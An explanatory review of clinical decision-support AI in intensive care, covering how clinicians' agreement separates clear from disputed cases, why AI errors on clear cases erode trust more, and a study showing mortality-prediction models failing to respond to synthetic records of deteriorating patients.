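# Clinical AI that fails on clear cases in critical care, and its effect on clinicians' trust

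## Clear cases, disputed cases and how clinicians' agreement is measured

Intensive care units (ICUs) treat patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Clinical AI in these units is mostly decision-support software, which gives clinicians a risk score, an alert or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. One worry is that this software may give wrong answers on clear cases, where doctors hardly disagree, even if its answers on disputed cases are reasonable. To test this, researchers have to separate the clear cases from the disputed ones, which is difficult because intensive care doctors disagree a great deal.

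### What intensive care staff decide, and which systems advise them

Much of the work in critical care is deciding whom to admit, when to start a vasopressor and when to discharge patients. Admission is disputed partly because beds run short and partly because, as *Physicians’ Views and Agreement about Patient- and Context-Related Factors* points out, the benefit of intensive care is uncertain for frail elderly patients and those with advanced disease.

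A vasopressor is a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors use one when fluids alone fail to restore blood pressure in a patient with sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. *Current use of vasopressors in septic shock* reports a 2016–2017 survey of 839 physicians in 82 countries. Norepinephrine was the first choice of 97%, but only 70% named the same blood pressure target. Doctors may therefore agree on which drug to give a patient but disagree on the target.

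Doctors have even less to guide them when deciding on discharge. *Delphi study to derive expert consensus on a set of criteria* describes discharge as a decision that has no established guidelines and that doctors often make under pressure to free a bed. Of 64 ICU physicians in *Intensive Care Unit Physicians’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools*, 23 agreed that discharge is a complex decision and 22 disagreed. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven ICU doctors and nurses in Bristol, none of them consultants, about the factors in a discharge decision. The interviewees mentioned trends in the measurements, earlier readmissions, weekend staffing on the receiving ward, and how the patient looks from the end of the bed, which is not available to software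 that reads only the electronic record.

Three kinds of system give advice on these decisions. Risk scores and alerts estimate the chance that a patient will die, deteriorate or develop sepsis, and may sound an alarm above a set threshold. Treatment recommenders learn from past records which treatment to suggest, such as how much fluid or vasopressor to give. Language models read a written case or a patient's notes and answer in prose. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of how a risk score could fail on a clear case. Two patients have the same measurements at one moment, but one is getting worse and the other is recovering. A model that uses only those measurements makes the same prediction for both, although the first will soon need critical care and the second is ready to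 leave. A doctor who had watched both patients would be unlikely to confuse them.

### What makes a case clear or disputed

When clinicians judge a case independently, the case is clear if nearly all of them choose the same answer and disputed if competent clinicians choose different answers. Both terms describe how much clinicians agree on a particular question, not how ill the patient is.

The best illustration comes from Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, who sent five written cases to intensive care physicians in the United States and got 94 complete replies. Each case described the patient's whole hospital course. In one, bacteria in the blood led to shock, failure of several organs and death, and 93 of the 94 physicians diagnosed severe sepsis or septic shock. In another, a patient with a history of heart failure and a suspected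 pneumonia developed shock and respiratory failure. Here 46 physicians made that diagnosis and 48 did not, mostly because they doubted that there was an infection. Both patients were gravely ill. One case was clear and the other about as disputed as a case can be. (Rhee and colleagues wrote the clear case to be unequivocal, as a check on attention, so it shows that such cases exist and nothing about how often they turn up.)

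"Easy" and "hard" describe one person's effort or confidence rather than agreement among clinicians. The physicians in this survey felt at least somewhat confident about 93.2% of their diagnoses, yet their agreement was close to random on the four cases other than the control. Conversely, a long calculation may be hard and still lead everyone to the same dose.

How common a case is does not determine how clear it is. A rare poisoning with a single accepted antidote would be a clear case, whereas discharging a patient after a long stay is routine, but many physicians find it difficult. Rarity still matters because a model has few examples of a rare case to learn from.

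Clinicians' agreement about a case also depends on what they are asked. In *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions*, Ramos, Perondi and colleagues (2016) gave 40 written cases to nine senior physicians in São Paulo. For patients in the highest priority class, the physicians always judged admission appropriate when beds were available. When asked whether to give the same patients the last bed, they said yes in 83.7% of answers.

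There is no fixed convention for how many clinicians count as "nearly all". The panel that drew up the discharge criteria required agreement from 90% of its 27 experts, while the experts who wrote recommendations for the vasopressor survey counted 80% as strong agreement. The number of judges matters at least as much as the threshold. In HealthBench, a large set of health conversations in which physicians grade a language model's replies, the typical reply-and-criterion pair has two graders. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the graders disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs. But if 80% of all physicians would give one grade and 20% the other, two graders picked at random would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so many disputed cases would appear clear.

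Some disputes also arise because the case is poorly written up. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. Even the missing context explained only about 3% of the variance, and the study used general health advice, so the findings may not apply to intensive care. Still, adding a laboratory result to a written case might resolve a panel's disagreement.

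Independence is the part of the definition that studies most easily fail to meet. *Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit* (Lopansri, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared successive diagnoses of 249 patients at seven American hospitals. An outside expert panel agreed well with the hospital investigators' final verdict (0.79 on a version of kappa, a chance-corrected measure explained in the next part), but the panel had seen that verdict beforehand. The panel's agreement with the treating doctor's first impression was 0.58. Agreement between early and late diagnoses also varied with the site of infection, averaging 0.24 for respiratory infections and 0.70 for abdominal, urinary and other infections.

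### How researchers measure accuracy and agreement

Measuring accuracy requires a reference standard, the answer against which researchers score a system. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, trace how the standard has changed with the technology. For a surgical risk calculator, it was whether the patient was recorded as having died or had a complication. For a reader of retinal photographs, it was the majority verdict of at least seven ophthalmologists. Clinicians have to read and judge what a language model writes, because there is no single correct paragraph to compare it with. A guideline can also serve as the reference standard.

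When clinicians disagree about a case, a standard based on their opinion is partly arbitrary. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of urology consultations in which an AI auditor flagged possible problems and three specialists decided which flags mattered. The specialists had the same transcripts and guidelines but agreed little more than chance would predict, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which specialist's judgement was used. A majority can also be wrong. Dahine, Mardini and Jayaraman (2016), in *The Perceived Likelihood of Outcome of Critical Care Patients*, gave 21 Montreal intensivists five real cases and compared their forecasts with what had happened. On two of the five, most were wrong about whether the patient would survive intensive care. A clear case is therefore one on which a wrong answer will look wrong to nearly every clinician, which is what matters for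 trust. Clinicians are usually, but not necessarily, right about such cases.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the system flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an example of why overall agreement cannot replace these two measures. Five of 100 notes are unsafe, and two AI judges each match the clinicians on 95 of the 100. One judge misses all five unsafe notes, so its sensitivity is 0%. The other catches all five but also wrongly flags five safe ones, so its sensitivity is 100% and its positive predictive value is 50%.

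AUROC, the measure usually reported for risk scores, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above one without it. At 0.5 the ranking is no better than chance, and at 1 it is perfect. A model with an AUROC of 0.90 misorders one pair in ten, but because the AUROC is an average over all pairs, it does not show whether those pairs would puzzle a doctor or whether any doctor would order them correctly. Calibration is a separate property. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk will have the outcome. Halving all of that model's risk estimates would not change its AUROC, but the estimates would then be half the true risk.

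Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters, corrected for chance. P is the share of rater pairs, counted across all cases, that gave the same answer. Pₑ is the share that would match if everyone answered at random, choosing each answer as often as the group as a whole did.

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the sepsis survey, 46, 46, 34, 29 and 93 of the 94 physicians diagnosed severe sepsis or septic shock in the five cases. Pairs of physicians agreed 61.41% of the time, compared with 50.15% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.1126 / 0.4985, or about 0.23, as Rhee and colleagues report. That value alone doesn't show that the physicians were nearly unanimous on one of the cases. With all five diagnoses to choose from, kappa was 0.29 with the clear case and 0.11 without it.

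Kappa can also be low when raters mostly agree, if one answer dominates. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two raters agreed on 75.0% of one group of questions, but kappa was only 0.34 because 72.5% of the answers were "False". The gap was wider in *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, where 91.7% of the specialists' ratings matched but kappa was −0.028. A set of only clear cases, all with the same answer, could therefore have a kappa near zero.

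A low kappa is not always an artefact of this kind. In Dahine and colleagues' study, 77% of the intensivists' answers were to accept the patient, and the kappa was 0.02. The other 23% were refusals, so the intensivists were far from unanimous, and a kappa so close to zero suggests that the refusals were spread across the five patients instead of falling on one or two. The share of clinicians who gave the most common answer on each case, together with the number of clinicians asked, is more useful than any kappa for sorting cases into clear and disputed.

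### Eleven consultants and sixty records

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) studied how disagreement among doctors affects models trained on their labels. They used ratings from 11 intensive care consultants (senior specialists) in Glasgow, who had each labelled the same 60 hourly patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). The consultants based their labels on six values: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, inspired oxygen, blood oxygen saturation, blood pressure and heart rate. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the last hour before a patient died there.

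Agreement between 11 models on Swiss patients, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.174 for patients who were discharged and 0.267 for those who died. These figures reflect agreement between the 11 consultants only indirectly, although Sylolypavan and colleagues report that the consultants' own labels diverged to a similar degree. With five hours of data per patient and looser cut-offs, the values rose to 0.294 and 0.579, again higher for patients who died.

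A majority vote is the usual way to resolve disagreement, but it worked badly here. A model trained on the majority label of all 11 consultants reached an F1 score of 0.254 (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and 1 is perfect). The researchers then kept only the consultants whose labels a model could reproduce well, which they took as a sign of consistent rules. A model trained on the majority label of this smaller group reached 0.438, though it was only slightly better than the first on the five-hour data with the looser cut-offs. Some of the disagreement was also systematic, and a majority vote erases such differences. Two consultants with highly reproducible labels used the scale quite differently, one giving the worst grade to 10.0% of the records and the other to 1.7%.

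The poor scores should not be counted as failures on clear cases, even though a patient in the last hour of life ought to look desperately ill. No clinician judged the Swiss records, the 60 training records contained few examples of the worst grade, and the researchers had to translate a severity scale into predictions of discharge and death. Sylolypavan and colleagues leave the comparison of high-agreement and low-agreement cases to future work.

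### Two tools with the same average

An invented example shows what such a comparison could reveal. Take 1,000 cases, of which 800 are clear and 200 disputed, and two tools.

| | Clear cases (800) | Disputed cases (200) | All cases (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, correct | 760 (95%) | 120 (60%) | 880 (88%) |
| Tool A, errors | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Tool B, correct | 720 (90%) | 160 (80%) | 880 (88%) |
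| Tool B, errors | 80 | 40 | 120 |

Tools A and B both score 88%, but tool B makes 80 errors that any clinician would recognise, while tool A makes 40. Most of tool A's errors are on cases where some competent colleague would have given the same answer, so a doctor may never count them as errors.

Which tool is better depends on what the staff do with the advice. If they check everything, they will catch most of tool B's blunders, but they will be irritated and lose confidence in the tool. If they are tired and follow the advice, those 80 errors reach patients. Tool B is still more accurate on clear cases than on disputed ones. The worry about clear cases has a strong form and a weaker one. In the strong form, the error rate is higher where clinicians agree than where they disagree. In the weaker form, the error rate is lower where they agree but still high enough to produce obvious mistakes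 regularly, and evidence of this does not support the strong form.

The claim has three parts. The first is that the pattern occurs in real systems. This is far from guaranteed, because a model trained on clinicians' labels gets consistent labels for clear cases and contradictory ones for disputed cases, so if anything it should do better on the clear ones. The second is that an error on a clear case reduces trust more than other errors do, where trust means a clinician's belief that a system will help in a situation of risk and uncertainty. There are theoretical reasons to expect this, and clinicians do talk this way. One clinician quoted in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study in nephrology and obstetrics, said, "When the conclusion contradicts clinical common sense, the doctor cannot trust it." That remark is about trust,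 however, which can differ from reliance, meaning what a clinician does with the advice. The third part is that developers and hospitals can find such errors before a system reaches patients. To do so, they would at least need to report results separately for cases where clinicians agreed and cases where they disagreed, as Abou Mrad and colleagues ask of anyone who validates an AI judge.

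## Why errors on easy cases cost more trust

Most experiments on how people react to a machine's mistakes come from outside medicine. Participants look for targets, run simulated equipment or make forecasts with an automated aid, and the researchers control when the aid is wrong. Some experiments also vary how easy the task is for a person. This differs from how much clinicians agree about a case, but the two overlap, because when nearly everyone gets an easy task right, nearly everyone gives the same answer.

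### Trust, misuse and disuse

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe how trust leads to reliance. People form beliefs about a system from using it, from its displays and from what others say about it. Those beliefs shape their trust, which in turn shapes whether they intend to rely on the system. An operator who trusts a system and intends to rely on it may still not do so, because there is no time to engage it or because using it takes more effort than it saves. So a doctor who ignores a tool's advice on a busy night has not necessarily lost trust in it.

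Misuse is relying on automation that doesn't merit reliance, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. In intensive care, a doctor would misuse a tool by following its advice to withhold a vasopressor from a patient plainly in shock. The doctor would disuse it by ignoring a correct warning because the previous warning was absurd.

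Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what a system can do (this is different from the calibration of a risk score). Trust can also be more or less specific. A doctor might distrust a tool's judgement of whether a patient is in shock but still consult it about the blood pressure target. People's trust may often be much less specific than that. In the experiments reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after they had seen evidence otherwise. If doctors expect the same, an error on a clear case could lower their trust in the tool not only on similar cases, where they need it least, but also on harder ones.

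### Errors that people can see for themselves

*Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, 2006) reports the experiments closest to this question. Participants searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first study, the aid missed easy-to-spot targets for one group and hard-to-spot targets for another. The second study varied both the type of error (misses or false alarms) and whether the aid erred only on difficult trials or on both difficult and easy ones.

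In both studies, participants whose aid had made errors on easy trials trusted it less on difficult trials, and disagreed with it more, than participants whose aid had made errors only on difficult trials. Their distrust carried over from trials where they could see the aid's mistakes to trials where they could not easily judge it and most needed help.

Seeing errors on easy cases also made participants' own overall performance worse. They lowered their decision criterion, which in signal detection theory is the amount of evidence a person needs before reporting a target. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. If that carries over to intensive care, an alarm for a patient who is obviously well could reduce trust as much as a missing alarm for one who is obviously deteriorating.

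Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, compared three text classifiers that each made eight mistakes on 30 sentences. One made its mistakes on sentences that people find easy to classify, one on difficult sentences, and one on sentences that people find impossible to classify. Participants judged the classifier that failed on easy sentences to be significantly less accurate than the other two.

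Part of the reason is that participants tended to accept the other classifiers' predictions when they were unsure of the answer themselves. On the impossible sentences, they agreed with the classifier 67% of the time, even though eight of its ten predictions were wrong. An error on a disputed case may therefore reduce trust very little because nobody recognises it as an error.

A field experiment suggests that the effect extends to behaviour as well as opinion. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, showed current and expecting parents real mistakes by a chatbot that answers parenting questions. All the answers were equally useless, but some were more understandable mistakes than others. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. If the chatbot explains where in the car to install the seat, a person might have misread the question the same way. Hardly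 anyone would have misread it as a question about brands of baby food.

The 454 participants who saw the less reasonable errors lost more confidence than the 451 who saw the more reasonable ones. Their beliefs about the chatbot's performance fell 80% more, and their trust fell 75% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or some parenting articles, 39% of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% used it after the experiment, compared with 3.3%, though these are only about 6 and 15 people. The experiment varied how reasonable the error was, not how easy the question was, so it supports the claim about clear cases only indirectly. Still, errors on clear cases are usually of the less reasonable kind, since by definition hardly any clinician would make them.

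### Why one failure outweighs many successes

Trust also falls faster than it rises. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which the student could check against the raw readings before accepting it. The students had practised for about four hours and passed a test. They also knew the aid was imperfect and that they should always check its diagnoses.

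One group saw 20 correct diagnoses before the aid gave a wrong one. Their trust rose during the correct diagnoses, then fell slightly below its starting level after the wrong one. Another group saw a wrong diagnosis at the beginning. Their trust dropped sharply and recovered slowly over the next 15 correct diagnoses, but did not catch up with the first group's. A second wrong diagnosis at the end lowered it again, but by less than the first had.

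The loss of trust had some benefit. Students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Across all four groups in the experiment, 2 of the 44 students who had seen an early failure (4.5%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20.4%). People may misuse a tool most when they have not yet seen it make a mistake.

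Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that would have shown it was wrong. People who can check an answer may still not notice that it is wrong, and a mistake on a clear case reduces trust only if somebody notices it.

People are less forgiving of algorithms than of one another. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster, even if they had seen it beat the human. People also lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in the human after seeing both make the same mistake. A doctor who reacts this way would forgive a junior colleague for a blunder but stop using software that made the same one.

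None of these experiments tested intensive care staff. A specialist knows far more about her patients than an engineering student knows about a simulated spacecraft. That might make her quicker to spot an error, or more willing to overrule the tool without trusting it less. Evidence on clinicians has to come from experiments that give them wrong advice, and from what hospital staff say about the alerts they work with.

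### Clear cases as a sample

There is also a reason to expect errors on easy cases to reduce trust more, even without any quirk of psychology. A doctor often can't tell whether advice is right when it arrives. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) studied people in that position. When participants got no feedback on an adviser's accuracy, the trust they reported depended on how often the adviser agreed with them, not on how often it was right. Agreement can still be a useful cue if people take into account how sure they are. In simulations, a model that only counted agreements was poor at telling accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, but a model that weighted agreement by the person's own confidence could tell them apart.

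On a clear case, a clinician can check the system at once, because the answer is already obvious. Clear cases therefore serve as the sample from which clinicians judge what the system is worth on cases they cannot check. (Doctors can misjudge which cases belong in the sample. Like the confident but divided physicians in Rhee and colleagues' sepsis survey, a doctor may feel sure about a disputed case and mark a tool down for an answer that half her colleagues would have given.)

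An invented example shows how much one error can matter. A doctor thinks there is an 80% chance that a new tool is reliable. She expects a reliable tool to err on 1% of clear cases and an unreliable one to err on 20%. On disputed cases she expects error rates of 40% and 50%, and to keep things simple, suppose that she eventually learns the right answer to those as well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes this form:

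odds after an error = odds before × (error rate if reliable / error rate if unreliable)

An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. After one error on a clear case, the odds fall to 4 × (1/20) = 0.2, a probability of about 17%. After one error on a disputed case, they fall to 4 × (40/50) = 3.2, a probability of about 76%. For correct answers, the same calculation uses the shares of cases that the two kinds of tool get right.

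| | Error rate if reliable | Error rate if unreliable | Belief after one error | Belief after one correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 1% | 20% | 17% | 83% |
| Disputed case | 40% | 50% | 76% | 83% |

A correct answer on a clear case barely moves the doctor's belief, because even a bad tool gets most clear cases right. After an error on a clear case, she would need about 14 correct answers in a row on clear cases to get back to 80%, whereas two correct answers on disputed cases are more than enough after an error on a disputed case. Someone who reasoned perfectly would therefore also lose trust quickly and regain it slowly, so the pattern Reichenbach and colleagues observed need not be a bias.

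The effect of an error also depends on how much the doctor trusted the tool beforehand. If she had started out 99% sure that the tool was reliable, the same clear-case error would have left her 83% sure. Doctors may therefore keep trusting a tool with a long record after an error that would make them stop trusting a new one.

The doctor's confidence that the tool is reliable has fallen from 80% to 17%, but her estimate of how often it is right on disputed cases, which is what she needs to know when she faces one, should fall by only six percentage points. Before the error, she would have expected the tool to be right on 58% of disputed cases (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50%). After the error, she should expect 52%. If she now ignores the tool on every disputed case, she is treating it as much worse than the evidence implies, which resembles what Madhavan and colleagues' participants did on the difficult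 trials.

### When what is easy for people is hard for the machine

The example depends heavily on the 1% and 20% figures. With those figures, a good tool almost never fails on a clear case, so a failure is strong evidence that the tool is bad. This assumption is sensible for people, because a doctor who cannot recognise obvious shock is unlikely to be good at subtle questions about vasopressor doses.

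Dreyfuss and Raux set out this way of thinking as a model. Each agent has one underlying level of ability and each task has a level of difficulty. Success becomes more likely with ability and less likely with difficulty, and failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Designers of school tests rely on the same assumptions. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people go wrong when they carry over to the machine their sense of what is difficult:

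perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here λ ranges from 0, where people know which cases are hard for the machine, to 1, where they assume that exactly the same cases are hard for the machine as for them.

To test this, they needed a machine whose mistakes did not depend on how hard people found a problem, so they used the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. They gave it 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but it failed about one problem in five whether people found them easy or hard, so failing an easy problem was no worse a sign of its ability than failing a hard one.

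Other participants predicted that ChatGPT would do worse on problems that people find harder. Their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply as when they predicted another person's performance, so they made some allowance for the difference between ChatGPT and people. They also lowered their expectations more after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem than a hard one.

Suppose that, in the Bayesian example, reliable tools err on 10% of clear cases and unreliable ones still err on 20%. One error then lowers the doctor's belief that her tool is reliable from 80% to 67%, rather than 17%. If both kinds of tool erred equally often on clear cases, she would learn nothing from the error about which kind she had. Whether a steep loss of trust is justified therefore depends on how errors on clear cases correlate with errors elsewhere in the particular system, which developers can measure.

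The same habit of thought can produce too much trust. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people repeatedly assign mathematics problems to a human or an AI and see whether the answer was right. The AI was right 66% of the time on both the easy and hard sets, while humans were right 78% of the time on the easy set and 23% on the hard set, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. After 60 rounds, 34% of the participants who had worked with a human-like version of the AI chose it for both sets, compared with 15% of those who had worked with a version presented as a "black box". A clinician impressed by good advice on difficult patients might likewise stop checking advice on simple ones, where checking matters most if the tool's weakness lies in clear cases.

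Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds, but when they did, wrong answers had more effect than right ones. A model trained on these judgements predicted a change of belief in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, people were unlikely to change their view of a language model's ability in chemistry after it answered a basic question about colour correctly, but were more likely to if it answered wrongly.

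Vafa and colleagues then used the trained model to estimate how well people's expectations would match the actual performance of eight language models. GPT-4, the largest, had the best match for users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, with a weighted accuracy of 0.569. For cautious users who want to be 99% sure, it had the worst match at 0.379, only slightly below the other seven, which scored 0.381 to 0.392. GPT-4 lost its advantage because people saw it get impressive answers right and became too confident about its other answers.

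In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*), Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that language models tended to do better on questions that people find easier, which counts against the strong form of the worry about clear cases. But even the larger models and those trained to follow instructions still made some mistakes on easy questions, so there was no level of difficulty below which a user could safely stop checking. This finding fits the weaker form of the worry, though the study tested general rather than medical use.

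Such failures may come from flawed questions rather than the models, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that they often do. On some widely used question sets, faulty questions or wrong answer keys accounted for 90% or more of the models' apparent errors, though on others they accounted for none. After the researchers cleaned the sets and checked each remaining error by hand, almost every model still made mistakes on almost every set. These results show that a model can score well overall and still fail simple questions, but the models in all these tests are now old, so the results don't establish an error rate for current systems.

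The most recent test of reliance did not find that errors on easy tasks reduce it more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But people who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and people who had seen failures on complex ones bid $0.25, a difference that chance could easily explain.

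The experiment was large enough to detect a gap in bids of about $0.05, so a smaller effect could have gone undetected. Ratings of AI's usefulness did fall more after errors on simple diagrams, which suggests that such errors changed what people believed but not what they would pay. The gap in bids was marked among participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, at least when the tool had failed five times, but Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming.

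Anthis and colleagues suggest, as an explanation for the overall result, that people tolerate a tool that fails in unexpected places as long as they can see where those places are. The demonstration made the pattern easy to see because the diagrams ran from simplest to most complex or the reverse, and participants saw a summary afterwards. In an intensive care unit, errors on clear cases may occur weeks apart, in front of different doctors, with no obvious connection. Anthis and colleagues expect that errors with no visible pattern would reduce reliance more, but they have yet to test this. If they are right, hospitals could limit the drop in reliance by telling users specifically where an aid is weak, so that they can weigh its accuracy against their own, as Madhavan and colleagues advised twenty years earlier.

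## Tests of models that predict death and deterioration

Hospitals can't warn staff about a risk score's weaknesses until someone finds them, and the usual test may miss them. Developers set aside part of their patient records, often 10–15%, and check the model's predictions on those. If dangerously low blood sugar is rare in the records, it will be rare in the test too, and a model that doesn't respond to it can still have a good AUROC. Some researchers therefore create artificial patient records to test models on.

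### Altering the records of healthy survivors

In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), a team led from Virginia Tech, tested models that use 48 hours of intensive care data to predict death in hospital. They trained the models on two public datasets, MIMIC-III (21,139 records, 13.2% of them deaths) and eICU (30,681 records, 11.5% deaths). They also tested models that predict five-year survival from breast and lung cancer.

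The most detailed results are for three models trained on MIMIC-III. The first, a logistic regression, adds up weighted summaries of each vital sign. The second, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), is a neural network that reads the data hour by hour. The third, a channel-wise LSTM, processes each vital sign separately before combining them.

The team made most of the test cases by taking the records of five real patients who had survived with healthy vital signs and moving one or more values into a dangerous range. For example, a patient might have very low blood sugar for two days but otherwise healthy readings. The team changed six vital signs together in 126,950 of these records, two in 42,500 and one in 7,075. In another 970, they varied the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores eye opening, speech and movement, with lower totals for more deeply unconscious patients.

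The team made the last 12 cases by gradient ascent. Training a neural network normally means adjusting its internal weights to reduce its error. Here the team kept the LSTM's weights fixed and adjusted the patient to increase the error:

1. Take the record of a survivor to whom the model gives a low risk of death.
2. Calculate the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. For a survivor with predicted risk p, the standard loss is −ln(1 − p), which is 0.02 at a risk of 2% and 0.69 at a risk of 50%.
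3. Calculate how much the loss would change if each value in the record, such as the breathing rate in hour 40, rose slightly. These slopes together form the gradient.
4. Move the values a small step in the direction that increases the loss: new value = old value + step size × slope.
5. Repeat, so that the record drifts towards the boundary where the model's verdict changes from survival to death.

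The resulting patient gets steadily worse, with breathing that speeds up or blood pressure that falls over the two days. But a survivor's loss rises only when the predicted risk rises, so the method makes changes that already raise the LSTM's predicted risk. It is poor at finding a vital sign that has little effect on the LSTM's prediction, because the slope of the loss is close to zero for that sign. It may also favour the LSTM, which detected 8 of the 12 cases while the other models detected 4 each.

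Neural activation maps are better suited to finding ignored vital signs. The team plotted the output of 16 neurons in the LSTM, on a scale from 0 to 1, as one vital sign moved from low to high. Average activation changed by 0.14 to 0.16 when body temperature became dangerously low or breathing dangerously fast. Most other changes shifted it by only 0.01 to 0.04, and most neurons hardly reacted to blood sugar. This suggests that a high alarm threshold is not the only problem, since lowering it would not help a model detect a change that barely affects its neurons.

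Two doctors reviewed only 18 of the test cases, including all 12 generated by gradient ascent, and estimated the risk of death. The team inferred the correct answers for the other 177,489 from published ranges for vital signs.

### What the models missed

According to the abstract, the mortality models failed to recognise 66% of the "injuries" in the synthetic cases. Results for individual models varied a great deal:

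| Cases recognised as high risk | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abnormal vital sign | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several abnormal vital signs | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One worsening vital sign (9 cases) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Three worsening vital signs (3 cases) | 2 | 3 | 0 |

For severe hypothermia, the channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk of 1% to 8%, far below its alarm threshold of 22%. It predicted a risk of 1% for a patient who opened their eyes and spoke normally but showed no movement response, and 58% for a patient who differed only in showing some movement. The team generated every combination of coma subscores, including unusual ones like the first patient's. The logistic regression's predictions for the coma scale were sensible, with a risk of at least 30% for every severe case.

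When six vital signs were all dangerously high, however, the logistic regression predicted a lower risk than for the healthy patient every time. This kind of model can only raise or lower the predicted risk steadily as a value increases, but blood pressure and temperature are dangerous when they are either too high or too low. Thirteen of the 17 variables in the tested model had negative weights, so high values tended to lower the predicted risk.

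More advanced models did somewhat better. A transformer, a neural network that can compare all the hours at once, rated both very high and very low systolic blood pressure as dangerous, but it still failed to do so for very slow breathing and high fever. The article is inconsistent about random forests, which combine many decision trees. It describes them as responding well to most vital signs in the intensive care data but later lists them among the methods with low responsiveness.

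### How much weight the 66% can bear

The study doesn't support the claim in Virginia Tech's press release, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025), that hospitals relying on today's models would miss 66% of critical injuries. The 66% is a share of made-up records, and nobody knows how often patients like these occur. The team also tested standard research models it had trained itself, not products in use on wards. The word "injuries" is misleading too, since only the 970 coma-scale records, about 0.5% of the total, resemble injuries in the ordinary sense.

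Many of the synthetic records may describe patients who would rarely be seen in practice. A person whose blood sugar stays dangerously low for two days would normally have other abnormal signs, and intensive care staff would have given glucose long before then. The team measured how far the synthetic cases lay from the training data using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of values has to shift to match another. The distance was 33.4 for cases with several abnormal vital signs and 12.4 for ordinary test records. Pias and colleagues accept that poor performance is "somewhat expected" at that distance, but argue that it is unacceptable in a clinic because such patients could turn up.

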